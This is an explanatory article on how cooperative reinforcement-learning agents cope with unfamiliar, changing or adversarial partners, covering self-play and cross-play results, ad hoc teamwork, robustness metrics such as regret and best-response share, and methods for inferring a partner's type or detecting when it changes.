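# Robustness of cooperative AI agents to changing and adversarial partners

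## Why agents trained together fail with unfamiliar partners

Cooperative AI agents are programs that share a task with other programs or with people, such as robots from different manufacturers in one warehouse, or a software assistant and its user. Developers often build them with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward. Agents that learn side by side adjust to one another, and a team that has practised together can reach a very high score, but the score often collapses when an unfamiliar partner replaces one member. Researchers study what causes this collapse and how training can prevent it, including when partners change their behaviour, have different goals or try to make the team fail.

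The ego agent is the agent being trained or tested. A partner is any other agent or person it acts alongside, whatever that partner intends. Many papers use "teammate" or "co-player" instead of "partner".

### Policies, rewards and returns

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of an agent taking each available action, based on what it has observed so far. Researchers usually model several policies acting at once as a Markov game. At every step, each agent picks an action, and the actions and the current state together determine the rewards and the probability of each possible next state. Agents with a shared reward all receive the same number, so their interests coincide, whereas with individual rewards one agent's gain may be another's loss.

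The return is the total reward of an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less: R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. J(π₁, π₂) is the average return when the policies π₁ and π₂ play together. A best response to π₂ is a policy π₁ that makes J(π₁, π₂) as high as possible, but it may do badly with any other partner.

Self-play trains an agent with copies of itself or with the same few partners. In a game with shared reward, it searches for the pair of policies (π₁, π₂) with the highest expected return J, and both policies can adapt to each other. This objective does not measure how well either policy works with other partners. Researchers test this with cross-play, in which they pair agents from separate training runs and record the return.

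### Two conventions

Suppose two cars approach each other on a narrow lane and each driver must keep left or keep right. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass and earn 1. Otherwise they block each other and earn 0. Keeping left and keeping right are conventions, which are ways of coordinating that work equally well, but only if all partners follow the same one.

Two agents that learn this game in self-play settle on one side, and chance events early in training decide which. The pair then earns 1 every time, the game's maximum return. When a car from this pair meets a car from a second pair trained separately from scratch, there is a ½ × ½ = ¼ probability that both runs settled on left and the same probability that both settled on right. The cars therefore match with probability ½, and their expected return is 0.5, though any given pairing earns either 1 at every meeting or 0 at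 every meeting. With k equally good conventions, the expected return falls to 1/k. A bias shared across runs raises the match rate: if each run settles on left with probability p, the rate is p² + (1 − p)², or 0.82 when p is 0.9. Mismatches occur even though each agent plays a best response to the partner it trained with.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe a game with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one, and earn a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine levers worth 1, but separately trained agents may settle on different ones, so they can expect about 0.11 when paired. Both would earn 0.9 by pulling the tenth lever, but self-play never selects it because an agent playing with a copy of itself earns more with any of the others.

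Most experiments use richer games, and the software library *JaxAHT* (2026) treats three of them as standard. In Overcooked, two cooks in a small grid-world kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then plate and serve it for 20 points, which they share as a team. Both cooks see the whole kitchen, and its layout determines whether their main difficulty is avoiding collisions or dividing the work. In the card game Hanabi, players build one ordered stack of cards per colour, for at most 25 points, and see everyone's hand except their own. They learn about their own cards from a limited supply of hints about colour or rank, and from what they can infer from a partner's moves. In Level-Based Foraging, agents walk around a grid to collect food items. Agents and items have different levels, so an agent must work out when to team up to collect an item, and with whom.

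Hu and colleagues trained twelve Hanabi agents with the Simplified Action Decoder, a strong self-play method, varying the random seed and the network architecture. The agents averaged 23.97 points with the partners they had trained with, but only 2.52 when paired with one another. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to signal a discard of the first card, and its partner took the hint as a signal to play the second. Such misreadings do serious damage because three wrongly played cards end the game.

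The gap between self-play and cross-play scores depends on how the agents are trained. When the agents also had to predict whether each card was playable, cross-play rose to 17.65, with no loss in self-play. Good cross-play scores with similar agents are still a poor predictor of how well an agent plays with people. A published self-play agent that scored 20.99 with agents differing from it only in random seed averaged 9.15 with 20 members of a board game club. The same people averaged 15.75 with an agent trained by Other-Play, a method that discourages arbitrary conventions, so a lack of skill on their part cannot explain the lower score.

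### The Overcooked experiments

Self-play became known for its success in competitive games such as Go. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why that success need not carry over to cooperation. In a zero-sum game, an agent plans for the worst its opponent can do, so the opponent's mistakes can only help it. In the paper's illustration, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7. When the reward is shared, the agent plans for the best its partner can do, so it gets less than it expected if the partner departs from that plan. In the illustration, it gets 1 point instead of the 8 it expected.

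They built the Overcooked environment to test this, with five kitchen layouts. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) still evaluates agents on all five. For each layout, they gathered between 12 and 17 usable games played by pairs of people and split the games into two sets. They used each set to train a model of a human player by behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to predict the action a person took in a given situation. One model served as a training partner, and the other, the human proxy, stood in for an unfamiliar person during testing.

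Some agents trained without human data, either in self-play or in a population of three in which altered copies of the best agent replaced the worst. Replacing agents this way does little to keep the partners different from one another. Another agent trained by reinforcement learning with the first human model as its partner. Carroll and colleagues then paired each agent with the proxy for 400 time steps. The self-play and population agents played excellently with themselves, but with the proxy they struggled to match the score of the cloned human model. The agent trained with the human model did much better. Clumsy play by the proxy explains only part of the drop, because an agent trained directly with the proxy, included as an upper bound, also scored far above the self-play agents.

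In a study that followed, 60 people each played all five layouts with one kind of agent. The agents ranked in the same order as before, but the margin was smaller. The agent trained with the human model beat both rivals in three layouts and roughly tied with the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant (p = .01 against self-play, p < .01 against the population agents). A smaller margin is to be expected, since a cloned model probably resembles another cloned model more than it resembles a person. Carroll and colleagues also suspect that people learned the self-play agents' habits and adapted to them, which the proxy could not do.

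In Coordination Ring, a kitchen with a circular corridor, the self-play agents usually expected everyone to move in one direction during a given part of the task, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, the agents used only one of the two pots and stood waiting for its soup while the person filled the other.

Conventions may not explain all of these failures. An agent that trains only with itself encounters few situations, whereas a cloned human is more erratic and exposes its partner to many more. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely because the population agents also lost points, as did a planning program that can compute a course of action from any state. They conceded, however, that training on a wide enough set of states might recover most of the loss. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) tested the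 idea by adding states that an unknown partner might bring about to the training. It attributes most of the failures to poor coverage of states and concludes that the original Overcooked is unsuitable as a benchmark for coordination with strangers.

Conventions do play some part. In a study with 25 people on Overcooked's Coordination Ring layout, *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) found that human players follow several different conventions. Its best agent did well both because it had discovered more than one of them and because it coped better when a partner deviated. Overcooked is therefore good evidence that self-play agents fail with strangers, but weak evidence about why. The lever game and the misread hints in Hanabi are stronger evidence that conventions are the reason.

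### Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination

The problem predates deep reinforcement learning. In *Coordination and Adaptation in Impromptu Teams* (2005), Bowling and McCracken studied a robot footballer that joins a team of unfamiliar players, each with its own skills, strategies and coordination mechanisms. They proposed one technique based on adapting to the team and another based on prediction.

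In 2010, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues gave the problem its current name in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* and challenged the field to create an agent able to "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates" on tasks to which all of them can contribute. Their example is a cycling accident in a foreign park, where several bystanders want to help but share no language and don't know who has a phone or first aid training. The paper also proposes evaluating rival agents by substituting each into the same teams and comparing the scores.

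Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, reduce ad hoc teamwork to three assumptions:

- The ego agent has had no chance to coordinate beforehand, whether by joint training or by agreeing on roles.
- It has no control over its partners. It may influence what they do, but it cannot rewrite their policies or their ways of learning.
- All agents have a common objective. A partner may have further aims of its own, as a striker may have a bonus for goals, provided that these do not conflict with the common task.

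Hu and colleagues frame zero-shot coordination as a problem for the agents' designers. They imagine several firms whose self-driving cars will meet in traffic, and ask which learning rule the firms should all adopt if they cannot coordinate on the strategies it produces. An ad hoc agent typically learns about its partners during play, whereas a zero-shot agent starts with a finished policy and has no time to revise it. The zero-shot agent also needs to succeed only with agents designed for zero-shot coordination, rather than with any competent partner, as an ad hoc agent must. Mirsky and colleagues class zero-shot coordination as a special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents receive identical rewards.

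According to *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021), an optimal algorithm for the zero-shot problem as Hu and colleagues define it still breaks some ties arbitrarily. Designers would then have to agree in advance on how to break them, but the zero-shot setting is supposed to exclude such arbitrary choices.

### Four ways a partner can depart from training

Suppose the two cars on the narrow lane meet repeatedly, and the ego agent keeps left while its partner follows another convention and always keeps right. The ego agent earns nothing at first. If it can learn during play, it can recognize the partner's habit within one or two meetings, switch sides, and earn 1 at each meeting after that. A Hanabi convention covers many more situations, so it takes longer to learn.

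This remedy is less reliable when behaviour changes over time. If both cars copy the side the other took last time, then after one mismatch they swap sides at every meeting and never pass. The people in the Overcooked study adapted more helpfully, learning the route the agent kept taking in one cramped kitchen and staying out of its way. Mirsky and colleagues report that most methods that classify partners into types assume a partner's type stays fixed, and that few approaches can handle a partner who is learning at the same time.

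Partners can also want different things. A driver who lives on the right-hand side may gain from keeping right whatever the other car does, and if that driver moves house, what the ego agent has learned about them becomes misleading. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a two-ingredient version of Overcooked. A person who dislikes onions is willing to cooperate but picks up only tomatoes. Their partner is an agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play, a method that takes training partners from several self-play runs at various stages of learning. The agent ignores the person's choice and adds onions to the tomatoes, producing soups worth nothing.

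Finally, a partner may intend harm. If the second driver receives a reward of 1 for every mismatch, any predictable ego agent ends up with 0. The ego agent can guarantee itself at most 0.5, by choosing a side at random each time. The predictability that a hostile partner exploits is also what a cooperative partner needs, and the ego agent cannot tell from a single blocked lane which kind of partner it has met.

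Work on ad hoc teamwork normally excludes this last case. Stone and colleagues describe teams whose goals are "perfectly aligned", and draw their test partners from teams that reach a minimum score. Mirsky and colleagues allow individual goals only "as long as these are not purely adversarial to the shared one". *JaxAHT* defines the problem as fully cooperative, with one reward for the whole team.

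The Overcooked experiments excluded uncooperative people from both the human models and the evaluation. Carroll and colleagues built the models only from pairs who scored above roughly what one person could manage alone. In the study with 60 participants, many people made little attempt to cook and instead watched the agent and got in its way, possibly to see what would make it fail. Carroll and colleagues discarded those games along with broken recordings, 41 in all. When the discarded games are included, the advantage of the agent trained with the human model over the self-play agent falls just short of statistical significance (p = .06).

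## Robustness scores computed from reward

To judge how an agent copes with unfamiliar partners, researchers usually pair it with held-out partners, which it never met in training, and reduce the resulting returns to a single score. Different scoring methods can rank the same two agents in opposite orders because they rest on different assumptions about the partners an agent will meet in use.

### Substituting agents into the same teams

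The substitution test of Stone and colleagues compares two candidate agents, a₀ and a₁. It needs a set of tasks, a pool of possible partners, and a score s(B, d) for a team B on a task d, such as the number of goals scored. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a task d at random.
2. Draw a team of at least two agents from the pool, choosing only among teams whose expected score on d reaches a minimum, s_min.
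3. Remove one member at random, which leaves the incomplete team B⁻.
4. Let each candidate fill the vacancy in turn, and add s({a₀} ∪ B⁻, d) to the first candidate's total and s({a₁} ∪ B⁻, d) to the second's.

After many rounds, the candidate with the higher total reward is the better ad hoc partner. Both candidates face the same tasks and partners, so neither benefits from being assigned easier ones. The result holds only for that pool of partners and set of tasks, and it does not show how much a third agent might have earned in the same teams.

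Most later work reports a mean return for each agent instead. If e is the ego agent's policy and p₁ to pₙ are the held-out partners, then:

mean return = (1/n) Σᵢ J(e, pᵢ)

One robustness score is the agent's expected return with a partner drawn at random from the test set. *JaxAHT* describes weighting all partners equally as common practice.

### Cross-play between training runs

Mean return with held-out partners describes one finished agent. Researchers who want to judge a training algorithm often use cross-play, for which Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the usual formulas. The algorithm trains S pairs of agents, each from a different random seed. The two agents in a pair may have different positions in the game, so the score for runs i and j averages both ways of mixing them (the superscript marks the position):

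XP(i, j) = ½ [J(πᵢ¹, πⱼ²) + J(πⱼ¹, πᵢ²)]

mean self-play = (1/S) Σᵢ XP(i, i)

mean cross-play = 1/(S(S − 1)) Σ XP(i, j), over all i ≠ j

The mean cross-play score measures how well agents from independent training runs cooperate. Subtracting it from the mean self-play score shows how much of a team's score depends on its members having trained together. For the twelve Hanabi agents of Hu and colleagues, this gap was 21.45 points.

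A small gap does not show that agents are skilled, since agents that never score have a gap of 0. Wolski and colleagues tested whether different implementations of an algorithm cooperate as well as different runs do. To avoid this problem, they discarded the 11 of their 22 implementations that had a mean self-play score below 5. Cross-play scores can also exceed self-play scores when the partners differ in skill. In the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), a Hanabi agent that imitates human players generally scored higher with stronger agents trained to stay close to human play than with itself.

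A few poor runs can distort the average. In one implementation, three of the eight runs (38%) were noticeably weaker than the rest, and 18 of the 28 possible pairings (64%) included at least one of them. When Wolski and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of a score, they use each run in only one pairing, so the pairings are independent, as valid confidence intervals require.

Cross-play scores also depend on which algorithms trained the partners. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, distinguish cross-play within one algorithm from cross-play between algorithms. Cross-play within one algorithm is easy to run but doesn't show how agents would do with partners from other sources. Cross-play between algorithms tests a wider range of partners, although the chosen algorithms may not be representative. Either score can be higher.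 For example, Hanabi agents trained with the self-play method VDN averaged 7.70 with other VDN agents and 9.97 with agents from other methods.

Yu and colleagues also trained 30 Hanabi agents with three self-play methods and tested all 900 pairings over 10,000 games each. They measured how often the test partner would have chosen the same action as the agent's training partner. This similarity had a correlation of 0.874 to 0.905 with the score, depending on the method. A high cross-play score may therefore show little more than that the test partners resemble the training partners. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) reports two scores to guard against this. One is from cross-play between agents trained with the same algorithm, and the other is from play with 40 agents whose training methods were not designed for coordination with strangers.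 The paper describes both scores as imperfect.

### Return, regret and share of the best response

A low return can mean that the ego agent cooperates badly or that its partner is weak. To separate the two, researchers compare the ego agent with a best response to the same partner. Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, define cooperative regret as the difference between the two returns from the same starting state:

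regret(e, pᵢ) = J(BR(pᵢ), pᵢ) − J(e, pᵢ)

Here BR(pᵢ) is a best response to partner pᵢ. One can also divide the two returns, which gives the share of the best possible return that the agent achieved:

share(e, pᵢ) = J(e, pᵢ) / J(BR(pᵢ), pᵢ)

Suppose two agents, X and Y, each play with the same three partners. Partners A and C can earn up to 100 with a best response, and partner B can earn only 20.

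| | Partner A | Partner B | Partner C | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible return | 100 | 20 | 100 | 73.3 | – |
| Return of X | 90 | 4 | 80 | **58** | 4 |
| Return of Y | 60 | 18 | 60 | 46 | **18** |
| Regret of X | 10 | 16 | 20 | 15.3 | **20** |
| Regret of Y | 40 | 2 | 40 | 27.3 | 40 |
| Share for X | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Share for Y | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | **0.70** | 0.60 |

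X has the higher mean return, 58 to 46. Mean return is the right comparison if the agent will meet all three partners equally often and a point is worth the same whichever partner helps earn it. X's poor result with B then matters little, because B could never have contributed much.

Mean regret always ranks agents in the same order as mean return. The best possible returns average 73.3 for any agent, so an agent's mean regret is 73.3 minus its mean return. Regret can change the ranking only when researchers summarise it another way, such as by taking the maximum.

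Worst-case return is the lowest return with any partner, minᵢ J(e, pᵢ). Y does better on this measure, scoring 18 to X's 4. The measure suits uses where the agent might meet any of the partners and a very low return would be unacceptable. However, the lowest return may come from a partner with whom no agent could do well. Y's 18 is close to the highest return possible with B, while X's 4 is a failure to cooperate.

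X again does better on maximum regret, with 20 points to Y's 40. This measure is also cautious, but it counts only losses that a better agent could have avoided. X misses most of the reward possible with B, but that is only 16 points, whereas Y loses 40 points with each of A and C. Maximum regret thus assumes that any partner may appear and that a lost point matters equally with all of them. *ROTATE* also uses regret in training, to find partners with whom the agent still does badly.

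An agent cannot always reduce its maximum regret to zero. In an example from Wang, Nativi and colleagues, two agents each fetch one of two objects at the same time and succeed only if they choose different ones. One possible partner always takes the first object and another always takes the second. If success earns 1, an ego agent that picks each object half the time has a regret of 0.5 with either partner, and any other strategy raises its regret with one of them.

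Y has the higher mean share, 0.70 to X's 0.63. This measure counts every partner equally, however little they can earn. That is reasonable if B is a beginner who will only ever finish one dish and the designers want beginners to get as much out of the agent as experts do, but less reasonable if the aim is to produce as many dishes as possible. The ranking also depends on whether returns are divided by the achievable maximum before or after averaging. *ConventionPlay* (2026), which tests agents with partners of limited capability, plots mean returns beside the average of each partner's achievable maximum. Measured against that average, 73.3 in the example, X reaches 79% and Y 63%, so X is ahead again.

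In practice, the choice of measure does not always change which method comes first. In the *ROTATE* experiments on Level-Based Foraging and five Overcooked kitchens, the proposed method came first on the same five of six tasks whether the score was a mean share, a median, an unnormalised return or a worst-case return.

### How ZSC-Eval generates, selects and scores partners

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, a toolkit for testing zero-shot coordination, reject plain mean return for two reasons. It does not show how far an agent falls short of what was achievable, so it says little about how well the agent's skill carries over to new partners. It also ignores differences in what the partners themselves can achieve. Their alternative is Best Response Proximity, or BR-Prox:

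BR-Prox(e) = Aggrᵢ [J(e, pᵢ) / J(BR(pᵢ), pᵢ)]

Aggr is the method used to summarise the shares, such as the mean or the median. *ZSC-Eval* uses the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. This makes the score more stable but can hide failures. If the test set held four partners like A, four like B and four like C, the calculation would discard three of X's four shares of 0.20, and X would win by 0.72 to 0.65. Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting the interquartile range alongside the score. The range would show X's failures here, but it could miss failures with fewer than a quarter of the partners.

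The toolkit produces test partners by giving them preferences. A partner receives the reward r + φ·w, where r is the game's ordinary reward, φ records which events have just happened, and w assigns a weight to each event. In Overcooked, a weight of 10 on picking up onions encourages a partner to fetch them, and a weight of −20 discourages it. At most three events have a nonzero weight, and the partner still receives the ordinary reward so that it has a reason to help. The other player receives only the ordinary reward. Both learn at the same time, so training produces a partner and an approximate best response to it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues generated up to 194 candidates this way and excluded those that could not deliver any soup with their best response.

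Many candidate partners are near-duplicates, which can change the result of a comparison. In the example, a second copy of partner A would raise X's mean share to 0.70 and lower Y's to 0.675, reversing the result. *ZSC-Eval* therefore looks for partners whose best responses differ. It counts how often each event occurs in the play of a candidate's best response and stores the counts as a vector θᵢ. It then computes the similarity of each pair of vectors, Kᵢⱼ = θᵢ·θⱼ, and uses the determinant of the resulting matrix to measure the set's diversity. The determinant is 0 if two best responses have identical counts, and it tends to grow as the vectors point in more different directions. *ZSC-Eval* finds a subset with a high determinant by repeated sampling.

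The calculation compares the best responses because partners who behave differently may still require the same behavior from the ego agent. The toolkit adds earlier versions of the chosen partners to vary the level of skill. These earlier versions earn about half as much reward when paired with the same best response. The test sets contain 20 or 30 partners for each kitchen.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues checked the outcome against games with people. They collected valid data from 145 participants, who each played with seven agents in two kitchens. They compared the rankings of five training methods obtained with different sets of test partners. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

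In Counter Circuit, a kitchen with a long central table, the correlation with the human ranking was 1.00 for *ZSC-Eval*, 0.60 for human proxies and 0.10 for partners trained in self-play. In Coordination Ring, it was 0.90 for both *ZSC-Eval* and the human proxies, and 0.70 for the self-play partners. The rankings differed most for COLE, a method that keeps enlarging its population of training partners. With the self-play partners, COLE came first in one kitchen and second in the other, but it came fourth in both with people and with *ZSC-Eval*.

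This evidence is encouraging but limited. With only five methods, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1.00 to 0.90, and all the rankings place plain self-play last. Training and testing also overlap somewhat, because Hidden-Utility Self-Play, one of the five methods, builds its training partners from event-based rewards much as *ZSC-Eval* builds its test partners. This method came first in 13 of the toolkit's 27 Overcooked comparisons, which covered more methods and kitchens. People also ranked it first in Counter Circuit, so the overlap cannot fully explain its high ranking, but in Coordination Ring they placed it third and *ZSC-Eval* placed it second. Further checks would help. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers rarely test whether cross-play rankings hold with people,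 and describes a planned study with 100 participants.

Changing the partners may affect these rankings more than changing the formula. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report both BR-Prox and mean goals for a football game with three attackers, and the seven methods rank in almost the same order on both. Self-play scored far lower than the leading methods, with a BR-Prox of 0.20, while the five best scored between 0.75 and 0.81 with overlapping confidence intervals. The formula did make a difference in Overcooked, where existing methods achieved a smaller share of the best response with expert partners than with moderately skilled ones. Raw returns can obscure this because experts can deliver more soup.

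### Choices that shape the score

**Choice of test partners.** An agent has an advantage if the test set contains partners like those it trained with. In the *ROTATE* experiments, Fictitious Co-Play did especially well with partners from independent reinforcement learning runs, which also produce its training partners. *JaxAHT* found the same tendency for COLE. *JaxAHT* tested a range of methods with hand-written, learned and human-derived partners, tuning every method and controlling the amount of training. No method came first on every task. Fictitious Co-Play was among the strongest, although its weaknesses had motivated several of the newer methods. *JaxAHT* suggests that earlier comparisons may have controlled computing resources less strictly.

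Weighting test partners equally is a convention, and few designers can expect their agent to meet each one equally often. Suppose the agent meets A and C equally often, and B's frequency varies. X has the higher mean return as long as B accounts for less than about 64% of encounters, and Y has the higher mean share only if B accounts for more than about 26%. A designer who knows roughly who the users will be can replace the equal weights with estimates. Worst-case return and maximum regret don't need these estimates, but they give full weight to a partner who may rarely appear.

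**How the best response is approximated.** In most games nobody can compute a best response exactly. *JaxAHT* trains a separate agent for most test partners, pairs all of these agents with all of the partners, and uses the highest return observed with each partner as the estimate of the maximum. Some of the agents under test still earned more than this estimate, probably because they had learned useful skills from many partners, while an agent that trains with one difficult partner may never learn to cooperate with it.

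An estimate that is too low can change which agent ranks first. If a better agent could earn 50 with partner B instead of 20, X's maximum regret would be 46, and Y would rank first on that measure with 40. Mean shares would fall to 0.59 for X and 0.52 for Y, so X would replace Y as first on that measure. The ranking by mean return would stay the same. Both *JaxAHT* and *ROTATE* raise the estimate whenever a tested agent exceeds it. This correction is sensible, but it makes each share depend on which agents were tested, so shares from separate studies are directly comparable only if the studies use the same reference returns.

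**How competent a partner must be.** Stone and colleagues count an agent as competent if it belongs to some team in the pool that reaches s_min on every task. *ROTATE* requires a partner to earn a return of at least K with its best response. Such a threshold excludes partners with whom no agent could succeed, but it admits a partner that cooperates only with its best response. It may also exclude weak partners whom the agent will meet in practice. A threshold of 50 would remove partner B from the example, and X would then win on all four measures: mean return (85 to 60), worst-case return (80 to 60), maximum regret (20 to 40) and mean share (0.85 to 0.60).

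## Recognising a partner and noticing when its behaviour changes

An agent can score well with many partners by working out which kind of partner it has met and adjusting to it. The oldest methods choose from a list of known types and assume that a partner's type never changes, so they are very slow to detect a change. Newer methods detect changes or learn their own descriptions of partners, but they also depend on assumptions about how partners behave.

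### Inferring a partner's type from its actions

Type-based inference starts from a list of types, each of which is a policy that a partner might follow. Designers write these policies by hand, learn them from data or generate them with reinforcement learning. During play, the agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each type, and updates it after every action it observes:

1. For each type k, find the likelihood P(a | s, k), the probability that a partner of this type would take the observed action a in state s.
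2. Multiply the belief in each type by its likelihood.
3. Divide the results by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Choose the next action in light of the new belief.

Steps 2 and 3 apply Bayes' rule. Suppose that on the narrow lane a type A car goes left with probability 0.8 and a type B car with probability 0.2, and that the ego agent at first considers both types equally likely. After the car goes left once, the agent's belief that it is type A is (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. After the car goes left a second time, the belief rises to 0.94.

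For step 4, the agent can play the best response to the most probable type, or it can average each action's return over all the types. These two rules may lead to different actions. Suppose the agent believes with probability 0.6 that its partner is type A and otherwise type B. The best response to A earns 10 with A and nothing with B, and a cautious action earns 8 with either. Under the first rule, the agent plays the best response to A, with an expected return of 6, while under the second it plays the cautious action and earns 8.

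PLASTIC, by Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, is the best-known method of this kind. Its variant for complex tasks, PLASTIC-Policy, keeps a library of teams the agent has played with before. Neves and Sardinha (2022), in *Learning to Cooperate with Completely Unknown Teammates*, set out how it works. For each past team m, the agent learns a policy that plays well with that team and stores a record of how situations developed. When the game moves from state s to state s′, the agent finds the stored situation most similar to s and checks what followed it. The closer that outcome is to s′, the higher the likelihood P(s′ | m, s). The agent then updates its belief:

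new belief in m ∝ old belief in m × [1 − η(1 − P(s′ | m, s))]

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule. A smaller η weakens each update, so that one unusual observation cannot reduce the belief in the correct team to almost zero. The agent always follows the policy for the most probable team.

Barrett and colleagues tested PLASTIC with more than 40 unknown teams in a pursuit game and 7 in simulated robot football. The method assumes that new teammates somewhat resemble past ones, but the experimenters did not ensure this, which made the test demanding. Neves and Sardinha nevertheless consider this assumption the method's main limitation, because PLASTIC may have no suitable policy for a team unlike any in its library. They instead copy the neural network for the most similar past team and continue training it with the new team. In two-against-two football with five teammates built by independent developers,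 they report close to optimal play from the start.

Language models can also classify partners. In *ReCollab* (2025), the ego agent plays the best response to a default partner for the first 20 steps. A language model then predicts which of five types the partner is, and the agent adopts the matching policy. The experimenters draw the partner's type once, at the start of each episode.

### Why a fixed type is slow to give way

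Suppose a type A car goes left 80% of the time and a type B car 20%. Each left then multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so ten lefts in a row take them from even to 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. If a type B driver then takes over, each right divides the odds by 4, and they return to even once there have been ten more rights than lefts. This takes about 17 meetings on average, because a type B car still goes left a fifth of the time. After a hundred lefts, it would take a hundred rights. The damping factor in PLASTIC-Policy doesn't speed this up. With η = 0.5, a left multiplies the odds by 1.5 and a right divides them by 1.5, so ten lefts still take ten rights to cancel.

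The agent recovers much faster if it allows for a change of type. Suppose it assumes a 5% chance of a switch before each action. It then adjusts its belief before applying Bayes' rule:

adjusted belief in A = 0.95 × belief in A + 0.05 × belief in B

This prevents the belief from ever getting very close to 0 or 1, and two rights are enough to tip it towards B.

| What the agent has seen | Belief in A, type fixed | Belief in A, 5% chance of a switch |
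|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ten lefts | 0.999999 | 0.98 |
| Ten lefts, one right | 0.999996 | 0.78 |
| Ten lefts, two rights | 0.99998 | 0.43 |
| Ten lefts, ten rights | 0.5 | 0.02 |

The drawback is more false alarms. A type A car that has not changed still goes right a fifth of the time, and it produces two rights in a row about once every 30 meetings. If the agent assumes a 1% chance of a switch instead, it needs three in a row, and false alarms come more than 100 meetings apart on average. The best setting depends on how often partners change and how much harm a mistaken reaction does. On the lane a false alarm does little harm, since a single left brings the agent's belief in A back up to 0.76. It does more harm in a kitchen, where the agent may have put down an onion and walked to the other side of the room.

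### Detecting the moment of change

Another approach is to detect the change directly. In *Ad Hoc Teamwork with Behavior Switching Agents*, Ravula, Alkoby and Stone (2019) drop the assumption that a teammate keeps one type throughout the task. They train a convolutional neural network, a kind common in image recognition, to find the change point at which a teammate switches from one type to another. The network takes the likelihood of each type over time as input and, as Mirsky and colleagues explain, treats it as an image, so a change of type appears as a visual pattern. In a modified predator-prey game, Ravula and colleagues found that their detector, ConvCPD, outperformed existing Bayesian methods for finding change points. It still needs a list of types to calculate the likelihoods.

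Detecting a change early and reliably matters most when a mistake can cause injury. *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation* (2026) considers a robot that shares a workspace with another agent, whose behaviour may switch once at an unknown time. At each step, the robot estimates the other agent's type, its next action and the probability that the switch is happening now. A detection counts only if that probability crosses a threshold within a set window around the actual switch, so an alarm after the window is a miss. The paper argues that safety depends on the worst detection rate across plausible operating conditions.

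An agent can also detect changes in its partners by watching its own reward, which requires no list of partner types. In *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* (2024), an agent called PACE uses recent play to adapt to its partners. When its reward suggests that they have changed, it discards this record and starts exploring again. In a version of Overcooked where agents see only part of the kitchen, PACE played five episodes with one set of partners and five with another, without being told when the swap would occur. Its success rate was 0.435, compared with 0.553 when the partners stayed the same. Two comparison agents achieved about 0.12, and the paper reports that their policies did not respond to their partners' behaviour.

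PACE therefore kept most of its performance through an abrupt swap. But reward is a crude signal of a change in partner. It can also fall because of bad luck or the agent's own exploration, and it reveals a harmful change only after the harm has begun. A single swap halfway through ten episodes is also an easier test than a partner who drifts gradually or changes back.

### Learned descriptions of partners

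An agent can describe its partner with an embedding, a vector of numbers that a neural network computes from recent play, instead of choosing from a list of known types. Similar partners get similar vectors, and the agent's policy takes the vector as an extra input. The agent can then respond to a partner that falls between two known types, though not necessarily to one unlike any seen in training.

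Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Teammate Adaptation in the Presence of Sudden Policy Change*, apply this idea to partners who change within an episode. Their method, Fastap, sorts the teammate behaviour it encounters in training into clusters, without fixing the number of clusters beforehand. It uses a statistical model called the Chinese restaurant process, in which a new behaviour either joins an existing cluster, with a probability that grows with the cluster's size, or starts a new one. During play, each agent must infer what its teammates are doing from its own local information. Zhang and colleagues report better results than several comparison methods on multiple benchmarks, both when teammates stayed the same and when they changed. They also claim that the resulting policy can adapt to any teammates, but benchmarks cannot establish so broad a claim.

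Team composition can change too. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) studies teams in which a varying number of members come from the same designer and the rest are strangers, as when two firms' robots share a warehouse. The paper uses a small game to show why training one ad hoc agent and copying it is not enough. Three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if the sum is exactly 1. Each stranger chooses 1 with probability ⅓. A single ad hoc agent with two strangers wins with probability 4/9 whichever number it chooses, so training does not favour either choice. Two copies of one policy playing with a single stranger also win with probability at most 4/9. But if one agent always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1, the team wins whenever the stranger chooses 0, which has probability ⅔.

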